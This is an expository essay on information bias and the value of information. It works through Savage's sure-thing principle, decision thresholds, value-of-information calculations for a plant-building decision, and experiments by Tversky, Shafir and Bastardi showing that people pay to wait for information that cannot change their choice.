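# Information bias and the demand for forecasts that cannot change a decision

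## What it means for a forecast to be irrelevant to a decision

Information bias is the tendency to seek information even when no possible answer would change what one does. A patient may ask for a scan although every result would lead to the same treatment. A board may delay a vote until a market report arrives, although its members would vote the same way whatever figures it contained. Organisations also commission forecasts for reasons that have little to do with making a decision, and whoever pays for these forecasts needs a way to tell whether they could have helped anyone decide. Decision theory, which studies how a person with given beliefs and aims should choose under uncertainty, offers a simple place to start.

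### The businessman and the election

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. The businessman believes that the result of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. But he concludes that he would buy if he were certain the Republican would win, and also if he were certain the Democrat would. So he should buy, and he doesn't need to wait for the result.

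Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. Take two acts, f and g, and an event B. If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that B had happened, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it had not, then he does not prefer f to g when he doesn't know whether B happened. If he would also definitely prefer g knowing that B had happened, then he definitely prefers g now, provided he does not regard B as virtually impossible. Savage also extends the rule to any finite list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers all the possibilities. This wider version is usually necessary for forecasts, because their results range over many dates, prices or vote shares.

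Some invented figures show why the rule works. Suppose the purchase would earn the businessman $30,000 under a Republican president and $10,000 under a Democrat, while not buying earns him nothing. If p is the probability of a Republican win, buying is worth 30p + 10(1 − p) thousand dollars on average. This is between $10,000 and $30,000 for any p, so no value of p makes not buying the better choice. An opinion poll can only shift p. If someone would make the same choice however they knew an event would turn out, no forecast of that event can change the choice.

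A forecast can be irrelevant to a decision even when the best choice depends on the outcome. Suppose instead that the purchase would lose $10,000 under a Democrat. If p is the probability that the Democrat loses, the expected value of buying is now 30p − 10(1 − p) thousand dollars, which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. That figure is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best option changes. The businessman now has good reason to want to know who will win, but he would still buy if a poll lowered his estimate of p from 60% to 50%. Only a poll that could lower it below 25% is useful to him.

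Savage has another way of putting this, which does away with the idea of waiting altogether. A person who will decide after the election can be thought of as choosing today among four plans:

- buy whoever wins
- buy only if the Republican wins
- buy only if the Democrat wins
- do not buy, whoever wins

The businessman can carry out the first and last plans on the list without hearing the result. He needs the result only if one of the two conditional plans is the best of the four.

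Savage remarked that "all too seldom" can anyone reach a decision by this principle, which is a useful caution against dismissing forecasts wholesale. The businessman's case is simple partly because he can only buy or not buy. If he could choose how many acres to take, he might want ten under one president and six under the other, and the election would then affect the size of the purchase, though not whether he made one. A forecast is therefore decision-irrelevant only if none of its plausible results would move the decision-maker across a decision threshold or change the size of a commitment. The word "plausible" is needed because almost any forecast could, in principle, produce a result so strange that everyone would reconsider. It serves a similar purpose to Savage's proviso about virtually impossible events, but is looser.

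### When the choice affects the event

The principle also has an exception. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who changed the election to one for mayor. The businessman now thinks that buying the property would improve the Democratic contender's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. The property is then a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but may be a terrible one before it.

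Suppose the purchase is worth 10 to him under either mayor, a Democratic mayor would leave him 100 worse off, and buying raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If he does not buy, he expects to lose 40. If he buys, he expects to lose 60 and gain 10, a net loss of 50. So he should not buy, even though he would buy after learning either result.

Pearl repairs the principle by requiring that choosing one act over the other not change the probability of the event. The principle then holds because the value of each act is a weighted average over the same cases with the same weights. The act and the event can still be correlated for other reasons, as when people of a certain age or education are more likely to seek a treatment.

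The exception is narrow, but it covers some common forecasts. A central bank that forecasts inflation can also move inflation, and a government that forecasts traffic on a road it may build will create some of that traffic by building it. Such decision-makers need a separate forecast for each option before they can compare the options. The businessman in the mayoral case gains by waiting until the election is over, which can look like waiting for information. But the winner's name is no use to him, because once the polls had closed he would buy without knowing it.

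### Relevant and instrumental information

In Savage's original story, the election is relevant because it changes what the property is worth, but knowing the winner would not change what the businessman does. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, the psychologists Bastardi and Shafir (1998) call information relevant if it could bear on the decision in some way, perhaps by making one option look better or by making the decision-maker happier. They call it instrumental only if it can change which option the person chooses.

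Bastardi and Shafir give the example of a fishing trip. If you will go only in dry weather, a rain report is instrumental. If you intend to go in any weather, the report is still relevant, since rain may spoil your enjoyment or lengthen the drive, but it is non-instrumental because it won't change whether you go. They add that the same report may well change your decision to take a coat.

A forecast is irrelevant only to a particular decision, defined by who is deciding, among which options, and when. A rain forecast that won't change whether an angler goes fishing may still change whether the angler takes a coat, or whether a neighbour paints a fence. Timing matters too. Once Savage's businessman has signed the contract, the election can no longer affect whether he buys, though it may affect how soon he sells.

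With a little effort, one can find a minor decision that almost any forecast affects, as a rain report affects whether to take a coat. A planning department that has paid for a long-range forecast can therefore usually name some small choice that the results influenced. That fairly answers the charge that the forecast changed nothing, but it does little to show that the forecast was worth buying, since nobody would pay for a private weather service just to decide whether to take a coat.

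*Nonconsequential Reasoning and Its Consequences*, a psychology article on how people treat missing information, defines non-instrumental information slightly differently, as information that may appear relevant but *ought not* to alter the decision. Bastardi and Shafir's definition concerns whether the information *would* alter the choice if the person simply had it. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a person changes course because of information that should not have moved her. Bastardi and Shafir's experiments suggest that having waited for the information makes this more likely. A change of plan after a forecast arrives is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the forecast should have changed the plan.

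### Where the term comes from, and what a forecast does to a belief

The term "information bias" in this sense comes from research on diagnosis by the psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave people a problem about three made-up diseases. A patient's symptoms and history point to "globoma" with a probability of about 80%. If she does not have globoma she has either "popitis" or "flapemia". Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A certain scan always comes out positive in popitis and always negative in flapemia, while in globoma the two results are equally likely. Should the doctor order the scan, if it is the only test available? Many of the participants said yes, even if it were costly. Baron went on to write the textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, now in its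 fifth edition, which treats information bias alongside the value of information. (Epidemiologists use the same phrase for errors in how a study measures its subjects, which is a different matter.)

A prior probability is how likely someone thinks something is before getting new information, such as a scan result, and a posterior probability is how likely they think it is after taking that information into account. Doctors call these the pre-test and post-test probability. *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) describes how a doctor works out the post-test probability and compares it with a treatment threshold, which is the medical version of the decision threshold and depends on the risks and benefits of treating.

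If the two rarer diseases are equally common, then of 100 patients like the one in the problem, 80 have globoma and 10 have popitis. The scan will be positive for 40 of the patients with globoma and all 10 with popitis, so 40 of the 50 positive scans, or 80%, belong to patients with globoma. The same calculation gives 80% for the negative scans. The probability of globoma is 80% before the scan and 80% after either result, so the doctor treats globoma either way.

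The scan is still informative, though. After a positive result, the probability of popitis rises from 10% to 20%, and that of flapemia falls to zero. Because the scan separates the two rare diseases perfectly, it would show which treatment to try next if the globoma treatment failed and the doctor could try another. As in the example of the fishing trip and the coat, the scan is irrelevant to the first decision but would settle the second. Participants who wanted the scan may have had such a follow-up in mind, although the problem as posed doesn't allow one.

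An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution, or a single date, for the arrival of a stated level of AI capability. A forecaster might put a 30% chance on some defined system existing within ten years. The level has to be stated because two forecasters who define the system differently can give very different dates without disagreeing about anything. How far a forecast moves a reader from a prior over possible dates to a posterior depends on how much the reader trusts the forecaster. Whether that change matters depends on what the reader is choosing between, which is not part of the forecast.

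### Inaccurate, irrelevant or too expensive

Critics of a forecast often run together three complaints that call for quite different evidence.

One criticism of a forecast is that it is inaccurate. To support this, a critic needs to know what the forecaster predicted, what happened, and how the forecaster's record compares with some simple alternative. For events far in the future, this evidence may not exist yet.

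Another complaint is that a forecast is accurate but changes nothing. Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't settle this, and neither can a forecaster's excellent record. Savage's businessman would still buy the property even if he had a flawless prediction of the election. To support the complaint, a critic has to show that the decision-maker would choose the same option under every plausible result. Anyone can check this before paying for the forecast.

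The remaining complaint is that the forecast does change something, but not enough to justify getting it. To support this complaint, the critic must estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the information rather than before, and compare it with what is given up to get the forecast, including time. For example, an angler who postpones a trip by a day to hear a better rain report gives up a day's fishing.

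A forecast's accuracy only partly determines whether it is useful. A reader who knows that a forecaster is unreliable will barely move from their prior, so they may never reach the threshold at which they would choose differently. Greater accuracy won't help if even perfect knowledge couldn't move them that far. But a rough forecast can be valuable to someone who is already close to the threshold and has a lot at stake. An inaccurate forecast that people trust may matter most, since it can lead them to choose the wrong option.

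Excess demand is the money, time or delay that people spend on a forecast beyond its value for decisions. (In economics, the phrase usually means the amount by which demand for a good exceeds supply at the going price.) If a forecast costs $50,000 and improves a decision by an expected $20,000, the excess is $30,000, so demand can be excessive even for a good forecast that somebody uses. If the forecast could not have changed any decision, the excess is the full $50,000. If it was free and arrived at once, there is no excess, even if it was useless.

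### Other reasons for wanting a forecast

People who spend more on a forecast than it can return in better decisions are not always making a mistake, because they may want it for other reasons. The simplest is curiosity about how things will turn out. People may also want comfort. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* describes experiments in which many participants preferred sources with a pleasant slant, even though the researchers had clearly shown them how accurate each source was. Most of these participants were willing to give up accuracy for the slant, although accuracy was still the strongest motive overall. A person may also want a forecast to help justify a choice to others. Bastardi and Shafir note that in decisions about other people's fates, having more information can make the decision-maker look and feel more responsible. Organisations may want legitimacy, which is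 acceptance by outsiders that they act as a competent body of their kind should. Auditors might consider a ministry or a large firm negligent if it made plans with no forecast at all. Officials and managers may also want protection from blame, so that if things go badly they have a record of consulting the experts. A person's motive for ordering a forecast does not determine whether it can affect a decision. A forecast ordered mainly as protection from blame may still change a manager's mind, while a manager who sincerely wants help in choosing may order one that could never have given any.

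## How to test whether a forecast could change the decision

Whatever someone's motive for wanting a forecast, they can find out before paying whether it could change a decision. They can ask the decision-maker, "What would you do after each answer?" If the reply is always the same, the forecast is decision-irrelevant. If the replies differ, the forecast may be worth having, and the buyer still has to work out how much it would improve the choice on average. The whole test has six steps:

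1. Name the decision, who will make it, and by what date.
2. List the options, including doing nothing.
3. Find the decision threshold.
4. Write down the plausible results of the forecast and the chance of each.
5. Work out what each result would do to the decision-maker's probability, and ask which option they would then choose.
6. Compare the expected gain from these changes of choice with the price of the forecast and the cost of waiting for it.

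Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed the mathematics behind this procedure at Harvard Business School. To evaluate an experiment in advance, they find the best act after each possible outcome, then average the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The same method works for a forecast, with the forecaster's answer as the outcome. Raiffa and Schlaifer leave the listing of options to informal judgement, and they admit that this will sometimes leave only one option, in which case a forecast cannot change the decision.

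### Deciding whether to build a plant

Suppose a company's board must decide whether to build a plant. The plant will earn $30 million if demand is high and lose $10 million if demand is low, while not building earns nothing. The board thinks there is a 60% chance of high demand, so building is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = $14 million on average.

*Motion Belief Action* (2026), a paper about physical decisions such as whether to open a part or brace against it, gives a formula for the threshold probability in a choice between acting and not acting: p* = −r₋/(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the gain if things go well and r₋ is the (negative) payoff if they go badly. For the plant, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, the same as for Savage's businessman when he stood to gain $30,000 or lose $10,000.

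A forecaster now offers to predict demand. She is right 70% of the time, whether demand turns out to be high or low. Out of 100 cases like this one, demand is high in 60, and she predicts "low" in 18 of them. Demand is low in the other 40, and she predicts "low" in 28 of them. So when she predicts "low", demand is high in 18 of 46 cases, or 39%. That is down from 60% but still above 25%, so the board should build. When she predicts "high", the probability of high demand rises to 78%, and the board should build then too, so the forecast is worth nothing to the board.

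A better forecaster is right 90% of the time. She predicts "low" in 42 cases out of 100, and demand is high in 6 of them. The probability of high demand after a "low" forecast is therefore 14%, and the board should not build. Building in those 42 cases would have earned $30 million 6 times and lost $10 million 36 times, a net loss of $180 million. Avoiding that loss is worth an average of $1.8 million per case across all 100.

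| How often the forecaster is right | Chance of high demand after "low" | Choice after "low" | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39% | Build | 0 |
| 80% | 27% | Build | 0 |
| 85% | 21% | Don't build | $0.7 million |
| 90% | 14% | Don't build | $1.8 million |
| 100% | 0% | Don't build | $4 million |

The forecast has no value until its accuracy passes about 82%, and each further percentage point adds $220,000. A forecaster who improves from 60% to 80% accuracy therefore gives the board no more reason to hire her.

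The 82% figure applies only if she is equally reliable in both directions. Suppose another forecaster predicts "high" 95% of the time when demand is high, but predicts "low" only half the time when it is low. He is right 77% of the time overall. But he rarely predicts "low" when demand is high, so after a "low" from him the chance of high demand is only 13%, and his forecast is worth $1.1 million. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a forecaster is wrong in each direction, because a single accuracy figure can be misleading.

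### The value of information and its ceiling

The general formula for the value of information is:

VOI = E_z[max_a E(u | a, z)] − max_a E(u | a)

Here a is an option, z is a result of the forecast, u is the payoff, and E means the average, weighted by probability. The first term is the decision-maker's expected payoff if she sees the result and then picks the best option. The second is her expected payoff if she picks the best option now. With the 90% forecaster, the board earns $15.8 million on average, all of it from the cases in which she predicts "high", compared with $14 million without her. A result that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to the total, as Raiffa and Schlaifer show. The formula never gives a negative answer, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result.

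The formula works the same way when both options have uncertain payoffs. In an example from *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026), a planner chooses between two campaigns without knowing how the audience will react. The first campaign raises the response by 12 percentage points if the audience is sensitive to a certain message and by 4 if it is not. The second raises it by 6 if the audience is sensitive and by 9 if it is not. The chance that the audience is sensitive is 60%. Without more information, the planner should choose the first campaign, which has an expected gain of 8.8 points. Finding out first raises the expected gain to 10.8, so the information is worth 2 points. All of that improvement comes from the case in which the audience is not sensitive and the planner switches to the second campaign.

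If the forecast is never wrong, the formula gives the value of perfect information. The board would build only when demand will be high and would earn 0.6 × 30 = $18 million on average, which is $4 million more than it earns by always building. No demand forecast can be worth more than $4 million for this decision, so if a consultancy quotes $5 million, the board can decline without checking its forecasting record.

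In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined buying the answer from a perfect clairvoyant. He argued that no real research programme could be worth more than the most one would pay the clairvoyant. This limit falls as information comes in. By Raiffa and Schlaifer's reckoning, once the board has the 90% forecast, worth $1.8 million, it can expect at most another $2.2 million from all further research into demand.

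These calculations assume that the costs and benefits can be measured in a common unit and that each extra unit matters as much as the last. The unit need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that a clinic director might use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of adopting a new drug and the cost of testing it. The second assumption fails for a company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt, because the loss would hurt it more than a $10 million gain would help. Such a company should not use the plant figures as they stand. Its threshold would be higher than 25%, and a forecast of low demand could be worth more to it.

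Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next year's sales, rather than a single event. The threshold is then a breakeven value. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a buyer deciding whether to accept a batch of parts without knowing what proportion is defective. If each option's payoff changes linearly with the quantity, the best option depends only on the quantity's average. A forecast that narrows the range around the same average may make the buyer feel much surer, but it will not change the choice.

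### The same forecast for different buyers

The forecaster who was right 70% of the time would be useful to a more pessimistic board. If the directors thought the chance of high demand was 30%, just above the threshold, they would still build, but with an expected gain of only $2 million. After a prediction of "low", their estimate would fall to about 16% and they would drop the plan. The forecast would be worth $2.2 million to them.

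*Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives a similar example in which two people bet on whether state A or state B is true. Each wins 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. After a free clue, one thinks A is 78% likely and the other thinks it is 39% likely. A further clue, which is right 80% of the time, is worth only about 0.02 to the more confident bettor, because even a clue pointing to B would lower her estimate to 47%, just below the 50% at which she would switch her bet. It is worth about 0.19 to the other bettor, because a clue pointing to A would raise that bettor's estimate from 39% to 72%. If the clue costs 0.10, only the less confident bettor should pay for it.

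So a buyer cannot use another buyer's figure for the value of a forecast. The decision-maker should also write down her starting probability before seeing the forecast, because afterwards she may find it hard to remember how unsure she was.

### How the test can reject a useful forecast

The test depends on the list of decisions and options that the buyer starts with. If the list is too short, the buyer may turn down a forecast that would have been worth its price.

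The forecast may serve other decisions. The board would build regardless of what the 70% forecaster predicted, but the company's purchasing manager might sign a ten-year supply contract if the chance of high demand was 78% and refuse if it was 39%. In *Motion Belief Action*, if a nudge moves a part, opening it becomes more attractive and bracing against it less safe. Someone who values the nudge only for the decision about opening leaves out its value for the decision about bracing. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. When the decisions do not affect one another and their payoffs add up, the buyer can calculate the forecast's value for each decision and add the results.

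Public forecasts can serve thousands of decisions at once. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) considers decisions in which the best choice depends on both what only the forecaster knows about the coming weather and what only the farmer knows about his own situation. One farmer might plant early if the chance of rain is above 40%, while his neighbour, who could not afford to replace lost seed, might wait until it reaches 80%. A forecast of 60% is useful to both, whereas an instruction to plant would suit only the first. A forecast like this can easily be worth its cost even if most farmers would make the same choice whatever the probability.

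Listing only "yes" and "no" as the options can make a useful forecast look useless, because the commitment may also vary in size. Suppose the board could build a smaller plant that earns $18 million if demand is high and breaks even if it is low. With a 60% chance of high demand, the big plant is still better, at $14 million against $10.8 million. But the small plant becomes the best choice when the chance falls below about 45%, and a forecast of low demand from the 70% forecaster lowers it to 39%. Her forecast was worthless when the only choice was whether to build the big plant, but with the small plant as an option it is worth $640,000.

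The board may not have thought of the small plant until a forecaster interviewed customers and found that many wanted only modest quantities. The test misses this benefit because no formula can value an option that nobody has thought of yet. But here the benefit comes from the interviews rather than from the probability at the end of the report. A buyer who wants new options might find more of them, for less money, by spending a week with an engineer or a few customers.

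A forecast can also matter for later decisions, just as the scan in the globoma problem could settle which treatment to try second. A demand forecast that doesn't affect whether to build might still affect whether to add a production line two years later. By then, though, the company will have its own sales figures. *Revelation Control* (2026) gives a precise condition for extra detail to be valuable: no plan using only the cruder information can do equally well. If the company could make an equally good decision about the production line from its sales records, the old forecast adds nothing to that decision, even if it was accurate.

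Sometimes a forecast matters because it can change someone else's decision. Suppose the board is sure to build if it can borrow the money, but the bank will lend only if an independent forecaster puts the chance of high demand at 50% or more. The forecast can then affect whether the plant gets built, even though it can't change the board's preference. If it raised the chance of a loan by ten percentage points, it would be worth about $1.4 million to the company. A forecast can also help people coordinate. A railway may not want to build a branch line unless it expects the plant to open, and the plant's owners may not want to build unless they expect the branch line. If both plan around the same published forecast, each has more reason to expect the other to go ahead. The test still applies in these cases, but the buyer needs to ask how the forecast could change the decisions of the bank or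 the railway as well as the board's. A public forecast can also do harm, for example by attracting a competitor, since the rule that information never has negative value applies only to a single decision-maker.

Judging forecasts one at a time can also undervalue them. Howard's 1966 paper describes a company bidding for a contract, which it wins if it bids less than its lowest competitor. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would be worth 1/96 and learning the competitor's bid 27/96, but learning both would be worth 29/96, more than the sum of the two. If the company already knows the competitor's bid, learning its own cost is worth twice as much, because it can then avoid every contract that would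 lose money. Information about the competitor is worth so much more because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Since learning its cost alone is worth only 1/96, Howard advises the company not to hire cost accountants or production experts to study its costs unless they charge considerably less than that.

### How the test can pass a useless forecast

People usually make the opposite mistake when they want the forecast and fill in the test generously. They may name a decision that is trivial, that the person responsible has already settled, or that nobody plans to make.

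People can invent thresholds as well as decisions. Suppose a manager claims that the board would cancel the plant if its chance of success fell below 45%. The 70% forecast would then appear to pass the test, because a "low" result reduces the probability to 39%. But at 39% the plant is still worth $5.7 million on average, so a forecast that led the board to cancel it would make the company worse off. In the test, the threshold is therefore calculated from the payoffs before anyone says what they would do.

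Another common error is to overrate the forecaster. Suppose the board believes she is right 90% of the time and does whatever her forecast suggests, but she is actually right only 75% of the time. Even if the forecast is free, the company's expected payoff is then $12.5 million, $1.5 million less than if it built without consulting her. An impressive record can also come from easy questions. If demand is high in 60% of cases, someone who always answers "high" is right 60% of the time without knowing anything.

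Companies that order several forecasts and act on the most encouraging one also risk acting on an overestimate, much as the winner of an auction does. In a study of oil lease auctions that Howard and Matheson include, Capen, Clapp and Campbell found that the company that wins a tract tends to be the one that most overestimated its value. In their simulations, with twelve serious bidders and as much uncertainty as on Alaska's North Slope, the highest estimate averaged about four times the true value.

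Buyers also tend to overlook the cost of waiting for a forecast. Suppose the 90% forecast is worth $1.3 million after its $500,000 fee, and each month of delay costs the company $400,000 in lost profit. A forecast that takes one month is still worth $900,000, but one that takes four months costs $1.6 million in delay and leaves the company $300,000 worse off. If the company must wait four months for planning permission anyway, waiting for the forecast costs nothing extra. The cost therefore depends on how much the forecast delays the decision, which may be less than the time the forecaster takes. A forecast can also arrive too early and go out of date before anyone uses it. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a report from Howard's research programme at Stanford, takes its title from this problem.

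Some delay costs have no obvious price, such as the strain on staff who don't know whether they will have to move. Raiffa and Schlaifer advise asking how much the decision-maker would pay to avoid the trouble, and subtracting that amount. The answer will be rough, but it is likely to be closer to the truth than zero.

### Telling a real secondary use from a rationalisation

When a forecast fails the test for its main decision, its supporters often say it is useful for something else. They may be right, as the supply contract and the farmers show. A simple way to find out is to ask them, before the forecaster starts work, to name the other decision and the result that would change it. For the supply contract, the purchasing manager might write: "I will sign the ten-year contract in March unless the forecast puts the chance of high demand below 50%, in which case I will buy month by month."

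Other people can check a statement like this by asking whether the purchasing manager has the authority to sign, whether the switch point makes sense given what the contract costs, and whether the forecast could plausibly reach it. The 70% forecaster can only move the board's estimate to 39% or 78%, so her forecast could cross a switch point of 50% but not one of 30%.

The timing matters because once the probability has moved from 60% to 39%, anyone can say that their switch point was 50%. They may be sincere, since having waited for information can itself lead people to act on it. Bastardi and Shafir suggest that people rarely realize they are seeking non-instrumental information, and usually seek it because it seems relevant, so asking the purchasing manager afterwards whether the forecast mattered would not reveal the mistake.

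The test works even if the decision-maker can't name an exact switch point. If the manager can only say that it is somewhere between 45% and 55%, the 70% forecast still passes, because its two possible results are on either side of that range. If he can't imagine any result that would change his mind, the forecast fails the test. The switch point he writes down covers only what he would do if nothing but the forecast had changed, so he should still reconsider if a cheaper supplier appears in February.

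When a forecast is meant to persuade someone, a slightly different version of the question should be put to that person. A finance director who says that a forecast will win over the bank can ask the bank, before ordering the forecast, what result it would want to see and whether it would trust the forecaster. If the bank would lend or refuse regardless of the result, the forecast can't help get the loan.

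A manager could still make up a plausible switch point to get a forecast approved, especially if another department is paying. One remedy is to ask the manager's department to pay a share of the cost. If the forecast really would improve the supply contract by $200,000, the purchasing department should be willing to contribute. Refusal doesn't prove that the benefit is imaginary, since the department may have no money left this year. But if a manager would use the forecast and yet wouldn't give up anything to get it, the benefit is probably real but small.

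## Experiments on waiting for information that would not change the choice

Asking a department to share the cost of a forecast is a rough test of whether its manager would use the result. Psychologists can test this more directly by giving one group a choice with all the facts and another group the same choice with one fact missing, then counting how many in the second group wait for the missing fact before choosing.

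### A scan and a holiday

In the globoma problem of Baron and colleagues, many people wanted a scan that left the probability of globoma at 80% whatever the result. The probability stays at exactly 80% only if the two rarer diseases are equally common, but the scan would be just as useless if they were not. Suppose popitis accounts for the whole of the remaining 20%. Among 100 such patients, the scan comes out positive for 40 with globoma and 20 with popitis, so globoma is still twice as likely after a positive result. A negative result rules out popitis. If each treatment does equal good, the doctor should treat globoma either way. The scan would matter only if globoma were initially less likely. If globoma had a probability of 40% and the other two diseases 30% each, the scan would come out positive for 20 patients with globoma and 30 with popitis, so after a positive result the doctor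 should treat popitis instead.

Some of the people who wanted the scan may have got the arithmetic wrong. The scan never misses popitis, and people can easily conclude from this, mistakenly, that a positive result means the patient has popitis. Someone who believed this would have a good reason to order the scan.

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and felt worn out. A travel company was offering a very cheap five-day Christmas trip to Hawaii, but the offer expired the next day, and the exam results would come out the day after that. The students could buy the trip, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to hold the price until they had their result. Two other groups had the same three choices, but one was told to imagine that they had passed, and the other that they had failed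 and would have to retake the exam after the holidays.

| What the students knew | Bought the trip | Turned it down | Paid $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Nothing yet | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, attribute this to people's wish for a clear reason to act. A student who has passed can take the trip as a reward, and one who has failed can take it as a consolation and a rest before the next attempt. A student who doesn't know has no definite reason to go, even though one of the two must apply. They call this a disjunction effect, because people find "either this reason or that one" less persuasive than each reason on its own.

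The table doesn't show whether the same students would have gone in both cases, so Tversky and Shafir asked another 123 students what they would do after each result. Two thirds made the same choice both times. Only about a third therefore had any use for the exam result, yet 61% paid to wait for it.

This comparison leaves out that about 30% of the students who already knew their result also paid the $5, presumably because they wanted more time to think. If a third of students pay because the result matters to them, and 30% of the rest pay for the extra time, then about 53% will pay without anyone buying useless information. With only 66 students in the group, the observed 61% is not clearly different from 53%. The holiday problem is good evidence that people will pay to put off a choice, and that more of them do so when they are expecting news, but it is weaker evidence that they pay for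 news they can't use.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the holiday problem and found the same pattern. They measured how strongly people's choices depended on what they knew, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The value was 0.30, compared with 0.22 for Tversky and Shafir.

They could not reproduce the gambling half of the original work. Tversky and Shafir had asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play again. If they knew they had won the first round, 69% accepted the second. If they knew they had lost, 59% did, but only 36% accepted when they didn't know how the first round had gone. The same students answered all three versions over several weeks, and 27% of them accepted after a win and after a loss but refused when they didn't know. According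 to Shafir and colleagues, the effect disappeared when $400 was added to both first-round outcomes, so that everyone was sure to stay ahead and had the same reason to play again. The gambling result is too uncertain to rely on after the failed replication, but the finding about paying to wait doesn't depend on it.

### Looking at the opponent's move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared how people play when they know the other player's choice and when they don't. Eighty people played a series of these games on a computer for real money, each time against a different stranger and without hearing how they had done. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew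 the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

Bastardi and Shafir also report that when players could find out the opponent's move before choosing, they did so on more than 80% of trials. Yet knowing the move can affect a player's choice only if she would cooperate after learning of one move and defect after learning of the other. Given the cooperation rates, this can be true on at most 19% of trials.

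However, many players who would have cooperated without knowing the opponent's move defected once they knew it, whichever move it was. By the reasoning of Savage's businessman, they should have defected without looking. Such a player earns more by looking, but she could have earned just as much by asking herself what she would do after learning each possible move.

### What people do with the answer

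Bastardi and Shafir also gave people who waited the information they had waited for. Their participants were Princeton and Stanford undergraduates. In one scenario, students considered registering for a course with very interesting material that would not run again before they graduated. One group of 140 learned that the excellent professor who usually taught it was on leave and that a less popular one would take over, and 82% of them registered. A second group of 149 learned that the usual professor might be on leave and that they could find out the next day. In this group, 42% registered at once, 2% declined, and 56% waited.

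The students who waited then learned that the less popular professor would be teaching, so they faced the same choice as the first group. About half of them declined the course. In total, 29% of the second group turned it down, compared with 18% of the first.

Few of these students needed to wait. Everyone in a separate group registered when told that the excellent professor would teach, so the answer could matter only to the roughly 18% who would refuse the course under the other professor. Bastardi and Shafir found the same pattern in three more scenarios. An admissions officer doesn't know whether a college applicant has an A or a B average. A loan officer doesn't know whether a mortgage applicant owes $5,000 or $25,000 on his charge card. A shopper considers a half-price CD player, but his amplifier has broken and he doesn't know whether the warranty will cover the $90 repair. In each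 case, the people who waited got the answer that a separate group had known from the start.

| Scenario, with the answer people got | Could have used the answer (at most) | Waited | Said no when they knew at once | Said no after the chance to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course: less popular professor | 18% | 56% | 18% | 29% |
| Admissions: B average | 43% | 74% | 43% | 54% |
| Mortgage: $5,000 debt | 29% | 75% | 71% | 44% |
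| CD player: $90 repair | 9% | 69% | 9% | 45% |

The chance to wait changed people's final decisions as well as delaying them. In the mortgage scenario, it made people more lenient, because a debt of $5,000 was good news to someone who had feared $25,000. In the other three scenarios, the answer was disappointing and more people said no. The totals include everyone who received each version, so the differences can't be explained merely by who chose to wait.

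In Bastardi and Shafir's explanation, waiting for a fact draws attention to it, so people give it more weight than they would have if they had simply known it. When the fact arrives, the contrast with what it might have been also seems to point to a decision. A loan officer who has waited to learn whether a debt is $5,000 or $25,000 naturally assumes that the amount matters, and reasons that if the larger debt would have meant refusal, the smaller one must mean approval.

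They tested this by changing the alternative while keeping the debt at $5,000 and three months overdue. Among people who had waited, 72% approved the mortgage when the alternative was $25,000, and 29% did when it was $1,000. When the alternative was $25,000 but just one week overdue, so that it wasn't obvious which debt was worse, those who had waited split almost evenly. When the problem mentioned no particular amounts beforehand, people who waited and then heard "$5,000" decided much like people who had known the amount all along.

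People also expect others to behave like this. When asked about a loan officer who had waited and then learned that the debt was $5,000, 70% predicted that he would approve the mortgage. Only 20% predicted approval by an officer who had known about the $5,000 from the start. Bastardi and Shafir take this as a sign that people infer their preferences partly from their own actions, as they would infer a stranger's, and so conclude that they must have needed an answer because they waited for it.

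The directors deciding whether to build the plant might reason in the same way. After waiting months for the 70% forecaster, they could cancel the plant if the prediction is "low", even though they should still build it.

### Could the questionnaire have produced the result?

People may infer that a missing fact is important when a questionnaire mentions it and offers a chance to wait for it. To see how much this hint mattered, Bastardi and Shafir had 161 people read that the cost of the amplifier repair was uncertain and then, before they could choose, that it would be $90. Of these, 75% bought the CD player, compared with 91% of those who knew about the bill from the start and 55% of those who could choose to wait. The hint could therefore account for about 16 points of the 36-point gap between the latter two groups. The other 20 seem to come from choosing to wait for the information.

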